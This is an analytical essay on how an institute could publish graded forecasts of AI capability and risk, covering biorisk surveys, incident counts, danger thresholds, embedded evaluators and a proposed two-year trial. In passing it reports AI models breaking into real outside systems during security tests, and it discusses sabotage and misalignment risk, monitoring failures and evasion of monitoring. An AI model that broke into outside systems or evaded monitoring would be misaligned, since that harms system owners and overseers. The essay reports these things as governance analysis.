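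Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, now expecting AI to automate its own research sooner but thinking limited computing power could still slow the process afterwards. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

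The acceleration could continue or fade, so forecasters have to allow for both. The early-2026 forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and error, made up a sizeable share of computing budgets. After that, companies could no longer get rapid gains simply by increasing that share.

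How much error a break in the trend would cause depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose the time horizon is 10 hours and has been doubling every 131 days, and the forecast's uncertainty band runs from half to double its central value. Suppose also that the pace of growth doubles on the day the forecast is published.

| Forecast | Central value | Band | Outcome if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
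| Three months ahead | 16 hours | 8 to 32 hours | 26 hours |
| Six months ahead | 26 hours | 13 to 52 hours | 69 hours |
| One year ahead | 69 hours | 35 to 138 hours | 476 hours |

The three-month forecast still holds after this sudden break, the six-month forecast misses, and the one-year forecast is too low by a factor of seven. A real band would have to be wider than this one, since measurement error alone can be a factor of two. The comparison still supports frequent, short-range forecasts, which an issuer can correct before the error becomes large. For forecasts a year or more ahead, the issuer could publish separate forecasts for steady and accelerating progress, with a probability for each. If it gave acceleration a 30% chance, readers could see that a 476-hour horizon was a serious possibility, which a single band around 69 hours would hide.

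## Whether risk can be forecast as well as capability

A safety institute can learn within months whether its forecast of a test score was right, but it cannot check forecasts of the worst outcomes this way because those outcomes are rare or have never happened. It can still forecast some quantities related to risk, such as incident counts or the result of a laboratory trial, and check them later. It can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but readers will have to judge that estimate by the reasoning behind it.

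### How little a quiet decade proves

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophic epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%. If the risk is constant and the years are independent, the chance of n years with no such epidemic is 0.997^n under the first estimate and 0.985^n under the second. The ratio of the first probability to the second measures how strongly those n years favour the lower estimate.

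| Years with no epidemic | Chance if the risk is 0.3% | Chance if the risk is 1.5% | Odds in favour of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 200 | 55% | 5% | 11 to 1 |
| 250 | 47% | 2% | 21 to 1 |

If someone starts out thinking the two estimates are equally likely, ten years without an epidemic would raise their probability for the lower one to only 53%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 247 years without an epidemic, and AI will change long before then. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, cancelling the evidence from about 133 years without one.

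An issuer could get an answer sooner by forecasting many rare events at once. If it gave a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events every year, about one a year should happen. This would test whether its 1% forecasts are calibrated in general, but not whether it can judge a kind of disaster that nobody has seen.

Short quiet periods are still useful for ruling out frequent harm. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks provide good evidence against a harm that would occur every few days, but almost no evidence about one with a 1% chance of occurring each year.

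### Experts on AI and epidemics

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% come from the most detailed attempt so far to forecast a catastrophic risk from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions about AI.

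| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and laws requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

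Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

An error like this also makes the risk forecast wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't. The overall risk forecast is then 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. Once the capability arrives, the same beliefs imply a risk of 1.5%, so the forecast was too low by a factor of five even if everything the forecaster believed about biology was correct.

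The experts probably would not have raised their estimates so much. A later survey by the same institute, which began after o3's result, asked different people about a slightly broader outcome and again got a median of 0.3%. The second group may have thought that new safeguards had offset the danger, or that the virology test mattered less than the first group had supposed. Some may not have known the result. An issuer can check whether experts change their estimates as they said they would by asking the same people again once the condition has come true.

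### A trial that surprised forecasters the other way

That later survey also included a question whose answer could be checked. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

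| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. But its results don't support the forecast that AI would more than double the success rate. Superforecasters did best here, although subject experts had predicted AI test scores more accurately in the 2022 tournament. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

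Forecasters had therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with little training match or exceed experts on biology tasks done at a computer. An issuer that turned such scores directly into a risk estimate would have overstated how much 2025 models helped beginners with laboratory work.

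After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimated probability of a major outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a sensible direction, but nobody can check whether the change was the right size.

### Counting incidents and software flaws

Incidents are frequent enough to forecast and score every quarter, but an issuer can count only those it finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which its models might have had internet access. The search found three cases of a model breaking into real outside systems. In August the company came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts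 and found no others as serious.

Anyone who had forecast the number of incidents for the first quarter of 2026 could not have counted that January case until August. The rate is even less stable than the count. It was 21 incidents per million transcripts in the first search and 0.008 per million in the last, because the last search covered a vast amount of ordinary activity.

An incident count can also be zero because nobody is recording incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting that turned off Anthropic's biological filters for its contractors also turned off the logging. An incident log for those eleven months would have been empty. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely.

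Software vulnerabilities have a better public record. FIRST, an association of security teams, already publishes a forecast, with a range, of how many the main catalogue will list each year. For 2025 it forecast about 45,500, give or take 4,400, and the total was about 48,000. This is close to a routine forecast, but it predicts how many flaws will be found rather than how much danger they pose. The Next Web reports that one Anthropic project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. If defenders use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, the count will rise even though the danger is falling.

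An issuer could reduce these problems by forecasting how many incidents reviewers will find with a fixed amount of searching. For example, an outside team could review a random sample of 100,000 agent tasks in the same way each quarter. The issuer could also forecast harm that is hard to overlook, such as hospital closures caused by cyberattacks. Such events are rarer, so these forecasts would take longer to grade.

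### Dates for crossing a danger threshold

A forecast that an AI model will cross a company's danger threshold by a certain date is hard to grade if the company changes the threshold in the meantime. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. In May 2026, Anthropic revised it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the company says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A forecast made in March that a model would cross the threshold by July could have been right under the old wording and wrong under the new.

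The new wording may well describe the danger better. But thezvi expects any leading AI company to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A forecaster would then be predicting the company's decisions as well as its models.

Informed people can also disagree about whether a threshold has already been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not yet doubled the pace of AI progress, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Both organizations had access to internal data. A forecast of when a threshold will be crossed therefore has to quote the wording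 that will apply and name who will decide.

Even a well-defined date for when a model will cross a threshold is only a capability forecast. To forecast risk, someone also has to estimate how much more likely harm becomes after that, as the biology experts did.

### Multiplying along a chain of steps

A modeller can instead divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply the results. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for attackers acting alone, using past cases and expert opinion. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make viruses as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

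When a risk forecast multiplies estimates for a chain of steps, each added step makes the result less certain. Suppose five estimates multiply to a risk of 0.3% a year, and each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% band for the risk extends by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, in each direction, from 0.06% to 1.4% a year. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of two, the true risk is 32 times the forecast, or almost 10% a year.

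The steps may also depend on one another. Anthropic's Risk Report makes this kind of argument about misalignment, mostly in words. It multiplies the chance of each kind of misalignment by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. For misalignment that is widespread but unnoticed, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit the damage. Thezvi objects that if the company had failed to notice the problem, it would probably have failed to contain it too. This seems right, so the share of harm that safeguards would fail to prevent has to be estimated assuming that monitoring has already failed.

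A chain also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of. Anthropic lists eight pathways and argues that they are sufficient, but thezvi disputes this. Missing pathways can only add to the total risk, so estimates made this way tend to be too low.

The advantage of a chain is that researchers can test some of its steps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) stresses that access to information is only one part of the path to a biological attack, and Active Site's trial tested another part, laboratory skill. After seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial would test those forecasts, and a large error would give modellers a reason to change that step of the chain.

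### Asking experts for the whole probability

Researchers can ask forecasters directly for the chance of catastrophe, but the answers vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times higher. A report that gave only the median of 0.3% would hide this disagreement.

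Groups also disagreed in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median subject expert gave it 3%. But *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* notes that both groups thought biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. Rankings like this may be more reliable than the percentages, though both groups could be making the same mistake.

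Some people inside the companies give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) says his estimate covers the next decade. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year.

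Hubinger's estimate is consistent with the "low" risk in Anthropic's report. The report covers only the models that existed in July 2026, and most of the danger in the next decade would come from later ones. But an investor or official who read both could not tell how far the company and its researcher disagree, if at all. Forecasts from both for the same period would show this.

### What "low" means

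In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low." It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had become less certain of them. The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about the change.

Doubt about an argument is a good reason to raise a small probability. Suppose the company is 90% sure its argument is sound, and puts the risk at 0.1% if it is sound and 3% if it is flawed. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3%, or 0.39%, and most of that comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Readers can't tell from the company's wording whether its estimate doubled or rose twentyfold between February and August, but with figures like these they could see what had changed.

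Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for the risks of automated research. METR agreed with the August rating of "low", but the two organisations could still have quite different probabilities in mind.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have studied how people interpret the probability terms in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as 10% or less. In experiments published in 2009, people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the terms were meant to convey. Their answers were typically much closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, and varied widely, partly according to what people already believed about climate change. Printing the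 numbers beside the words made the answers more consistent and closer to the intended meaning. A 2014 study in 24 countries found the same benefit.

Even experts can agree on a phrase while meaning different odds by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent of the CIA asked them afterwards what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

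Everyday words are especially poor at describing very small chances. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers both a 9% yearly risk of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million risk, though governments would want to respond to these very differently.

### Numbers and false precision

The best argument against publishing a figure like 0.3% is that it looks like a measurement. Journalists will repeat it without mentioning the 200-fold disagreement behind it. A company could also publish a reassuringly small number, knowing that decades will pass before anyone can prove it wrong. Sarma and colleagues support their advice to plan around scenarios by pointing out that defence planners prepare for an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on its probability.

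A rough probability can help planners decide how to spend limited money. The biology experts estimate that safeguards would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. At the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, this would save an average of 850 lives a year, or 85 if the experts overstate the benefit tenfold. A government can compare either number with the cost of screening DNA orders, and may reach the same decision with both.

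Using words instead of numbers also hides disagreement more than it avoids false precision. A company that rates a risk as "low" must have some range of probabilities in mind, or it could not distinguish "low" from "very low". It can publish that range without pretending to know more than it does. The UK government's National Risk Register similarly sorts possible disasters into five bands of likelihood. One band runs from 0.2% to 1% and the next from 1% to 5%, so the two estimates of epidemic risk would fall in neighbouring bands.

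The case for publishing is therefore stronger, provided that the issuer gives a range, shows how far its experts disagree and separates these estimates from the forecasts it can grade. A good record on checkable questions is weak evidence of who is right about catastrophe. The forecasters who best predicted Active Site's results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Even among them, the upper-quartile estimate was more than 70 times the lower-quartile estimate.

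## Who could issue the forecast and under what rules

A company, a safety institute or an independent panel could issue a routine AI forecast. Companies have reasons to skew their numbers, institutes depend on companies and ministers, and panels see little of what happens inside the companies. The best arrangement is probably for an institute to publish the forecast, companies to supply data in confidence, and outside evaluators to measure the outcomes. A two-year trial could show whether this works.

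### Lessons from budget forecasts

Governments also forecast things they have a stake in. A finance ministry that predicts fast growth can plan more spending without appearing to borrow more. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments' forecasts of their budget balance were too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, and the bias was worse in booms.

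Some of this was probably honest error, since few forecasters foresaw the 2008 financial crisis. Chile's record suggests that incentives mattered too. Its finance ministry must use independent panels' estimates of the long-run copper price and the economy's trend growth, and Frankel found no such over-optimism there. One country is weak evidence, but Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found less bias in eurozone countries with an independent body that produced its own forecasts.

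In 2010, Britain moved responsibility for its official economic and fiscal forecasts from ministers to the new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Ministers still set taxes and spending, and the OBR forecasts the effects of their stated policies. It publishes an evaluation of its own errors every year.

The OBR's forecasts have been biased despite its independence. For most of the 2010s it expected productivity growth to return to around 2% a year, and growth repeatedly fell short. The OBR had no electoral motive for optimism, so the most likely cause is that it trusted the pre-crisis trend for too long. An independent AI forecaster could make the same mistake and forecast too high or too low, but yearly evaluations would at least let everyone see repeated errors.

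In September 2022, UK ministers bypassed the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) by announcing large tax cuts without asking it for a forecast, and the government's borrowing costs jumped. A 2024 law lets the OBR publish an assessment of major measures without waiting for ministers to ask. If a safety institute needed a minister's permission to publish each forecast, ministers could block one by withholding permission, so the publication dates should be fixed in advance.

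### Companies, institutes and panels

An AI company has the best data, but it also has an incentive to predict fast capability growth to please investors and low risk to please regulators. Readers can't correct for these biases by adjusting every number the same way.

Wording can shift near a threshold without anyone lying. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible,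 but a figure with an error band would have shown readers how close the company was to the threshold.

A safety institute sells no AI and can test several companies' models in the same way, but it mostly relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had worked with the British and American institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. A company that disliked an institute's forecasts could give it less access. The UK institute also belongs to a government department that promotes the AI industry, so ministers may prefer a forecast that doesn't frighten investors.

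An independent panel has less to gain from any particular answer, but it has to work mainly from public information. A prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, rewards accuracy with money and produces a public price. But company staff could profit by betting on results they already know, and few traders want to tie up money for two years in an obscure question about test scores. Panels and markets would be most useful as a check on the official forecast, published beside it. Like Chile's panels, a panel could also set the value of the most contestable assumption, such as the doubling time.

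Outside evaluators are another candidate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report assessed current risks and made no routine forecast, but it shows that a nonprofit can get comparable access to four rival companies. METR designed the exercise to be repeated. It would have to choose between issuing forecasts and grading them, because if it did both it would be assessing its own work.

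On balance, a safety institute seems the best issuer, because it can combine access with public accountability. This is a judgement, because the evidence on independence comes from budget forecasting, where forecasters do not need permission from those they assess to see the data.

### What outside evaluators can see and say

Outsiders' access improved quickly in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun working with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it could not publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also said the evaluators should not hold shares in the company.

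Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR's six staff publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR may then disclose that Anthropic had findings removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on them.

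A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. The terms are narrower, as two of the pilots show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed questions | A handful of models and selected tests |
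| Limits on publishing | Required removals | Removals; staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Removals; no results on internal-only models |
| May describe the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but objects that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI's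 limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

Transluce's terms would seriously hinder the grading of forecasts, because if an evaluator cannot publish results on internal-only models, nobody outside can learn whether a forecast about those models was right. A company that joined a forecasting trial would have to agree to release the graded number, even if it removed other material.

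Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR discloses the social ties. The objection is strongest when an evaluator has to make a judgement, such as whether a risk is "low", and weaker when it counts how many tasks from a fixed list a model has completed, because a second evaluator can repeat the count. This is another reason to start with forecasts of simple quantities.

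### Trade secrets and dangerous abilities

Companies will object that forecasts reveal secrets. A forecast of a large jump in six months would tell rivals that something has worked.

Despite the redactions, METR published its main result on research speed at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a general capability index were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Companies have also volunteered numbers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concedes that releasing OpenAI's internal measurements helps competitors but argues that the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people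 oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Trade secrets therefore limit the evidence behind a forecast more than the forecast itself. An institute could reduce the problem further by forecasting how capable the industry's best model will be without saying which company will build it.

A forecast might also help attackers, mostly if it includes details such as which step of making a weapon AI will be able to perform. A forecast that AI will probably pass a test of biological skills by next summer is less dangerous. It would tell attackers when to try, but they could learn that by using the models, and they would still not know how to make a weapon. An institute could publish a broad range of dates for the whole test and give the results for individual tasks only to governments.

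### Securities and antitrust law

Investors may sue a company whose forecast turns out to be wrong. US law gives listed companies considerable protection if they label a statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. An error band with stated assumptions should be a better warning than the usual boilerplate, though courts have not tested this for AI forecasts.

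The protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and Anthropic filed for one in 2026. A listed company may continue to release forecasts during a share offering if it has regularly released the same kind before, but the matching exemption for unlisted companies covers only facts. A company about to list its shares might therefore have to suspend its forecasts when investors most wanted them.

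The timing of release also matters because an AI forecast could move share prices. In November 2025 people could download the OBR's budget forecast before the chancellor announced the budget, and the OBR's chair resigned within days. The issuer of an AI forecast would need to release each edition to everyone at once and forbid its staff to trade on it. An institute would have to follow these rules too, but it has the advantage over a company of having no shareholders to sue it.

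Antitrust law is a problem mainly for joint forecasts. If rivals told one another what they expected to release in six months, they could use the information to avoid competing. US regulators used to offer hospitals a legally safe way to share data on prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five hospitals, with none contributing more than a quarter of the total. The regulators withdrew this guidance in 2023, and it would suit AI badly anyway, because only a few companies are at the frontier and three-month-old data are stale.

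The third party is still a good idea. Each company could send its data separately to the institute, which would publish one forecast for the industry without showing any company another's answers. This should carry much less legal risk than a forecast negotiated among rivals, but the institute would need legal advice before starting. An agreement among companies to slow down raises harder antitrust questions than a forecast.

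### When a measure triggers a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed pacing AI development by how well models predict text. A model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.

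Pachocki puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for the first model to 2.1 for the last. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes limits that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

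Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the idea on 30 November. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it alone:

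- Loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, which comes after they have learned to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index.
- Developers can shift the number through their choice of training data or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

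The first objection seems decisive against using loss alone. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when loss stays the same, openly available models improve about half as fast as the best open models did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, even a perfectly enforced cap would leave about half the pace of progress untouched. But reinforcement learning has not made loss irrelevant. OpenAI's loss fell unusually fast in 2026, even though Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had cited growing evidence that gains from pretraining might be reaching a limit.

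Even honestly reported losses per token are not directly comparable between companies that split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. A commenter on the same post suggests that a company could easily make its loss look worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

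A limit can distort forecasts as well as measurements. The European Union tells eurozone governments to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger found that governments already over this limit were especially optimistic, wrongly predicting that their deficits would soon shrink. An AI company near a limit would have the same reason to predict that its next model would stay under it.

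A company should not issue the official forecast of a measure that restricts its own work. The measure should also come from outside tests or from several sources. Kaplan suggests combining general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An independent forecast of when each limit will be reached would show how long researchers have to improve their monitoring. But once a limit applies, the issuer also has to predict whether companies will obey it, so it should publish one figure that assumes they will and another that doesn't.

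### A two-year trial

A minimal trial would have eight quarterly editions, with at least one AI company taking part. The table lists its main features and the basis for each.

| Feature | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Safety institute, with all eight dates announced at the start | Evidence from budgets that independence reduces bias; judgement that this carries over |
| Capability | Growth in the cyber time horizon at a fixed computing limit | Evidence that the limit changes results and that growth is steadier than level |
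| Capability | Share of 100 secret software tasks, each at least a day long, that the best public model completes | Judgement; avoids errors from curve fitting |
| Use inside a company | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided | Judgement; OpenAI already measures it |
| Risk | Serious incidents that outside reviewers find in a random sample of 100,000 agent tasks | Evidence that raw counts mislead; judgement on sample size |
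| Horizons | Three and six months | Evidence from past errors and sudden changes of pace |
| Presentation | Fan chart with a 90% band, a sentence in plain words and the record so far | Evidence from experiments, mostly on inflation |
| Comparison | A simple trend and an independent panel's forecast beside the institute's | Evidence from the Bank of England's defence of its record |
| Measuring outcomes | An outside evaluator with no shares in AI companies | Judgement, informed by complaints about self-grading |

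The trial would leave out the probability of a catastrophe, which two years of outcomes could hardly test.

To set its first bands, the institute could combine the range of plausible growth rates with the error in the test. AISI's figures for cyber tasks imply doubling times between 2.9 and 8 months, with a central estimate of 4.7. Over three months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.3 at the slowest rate, 1.6 at the central rate and 2.0 at the fastest. If the test can also be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the two errors are independent, and each range covers about 90% of cases, the combined band for measured growth is roughly 1.0 to 2.5. The institute would have to say that it might measure no growth even if models were improving.

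The issuer would also have to fix its method before seeing the outcome. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. An issuer that could choose among these afterwards could count many misses as successes. The first edition should specify the tests, the computing limit and the rule on cheating. If the evaluator has to replace a test, it should run the old and new versions side by side for at least two editions, and grade each forecast on the version named in that forecast.

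The institute should never alter a forecast after publishing it. If major news arrives between editions, it can issue an extra forecast, but the original still counts. METR provides a good model for corrections. When Anthropic was about to revise part of its February risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

To score the bands, the evaluator could use the interval score, which rewards narrow bands but penalises misses heavily. For a 90% band it is

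score = width of band + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

A lower score is better. Measuring distances in doublings makes sense for growth. The band from 1.0 to 2.5 is 1.3 doublings wide, and one from 0.8 to 3.2 is 2 doublings wide. If the horizon grows by a factor of 1.6, which is inside both bands, the narrow band scores 1.3 and the wide one 2.0. If it grows by a factor of 3, the outcome is 0.26 doublings above the narrow band, so that band scores 6.6, while the wide one still scores 2.0. The institute should compare its average score with those of the simple trend and the panel, separately for each quantity.

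The four quantities and eight editions would produce 32 three-month forecasts. If outcomes are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is 4% if the bands are calibrated and 89% if they contain only 70% of outcomes. Seven misses would therefore be a sensible signal to widen the bands. Because misses can cluster, the evaluator should also report how many separate quarters contained one.

The evaluator would measure the outcomes and calculate the scores, and the institute would explain its errors. This could take a lot of work. METR's assessment at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Repeating it every quarter would occupy the same people for most of the year. The trial needs only one number from inside each company, which should take less work to check once the method is settled.

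After a miss, the institute should publish the outcome and a new forecast together, because a revised forecast repaired much of the damage in the UK experiment. It can agree on the wording in advance so nobody has to draft it under pressure: "We expected the cyber time horizon to grow by a factor of 1.6, with a 90% band from 1.0 to 2.5. It grew by a factor of 3. This is our third miss in 12 forecasts, when we would expect about one. We have widened our band for next quarter and explain why below." The institute should also say whether the simple trend and the panel did better or worse than its own forecast.

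After the eighth edition has been graded, an outside reviewer should recommend whether to continue. A reasonable standard is that the institute had fewer than seven misses, scored better than the simple trend on at least half of the quantities, published every edition on time, and tested whether readers understood the charts. If the institute could not beat the trend, it could publish the trend with well-calibrated uncertainty bands and have its staff work on better measurements.
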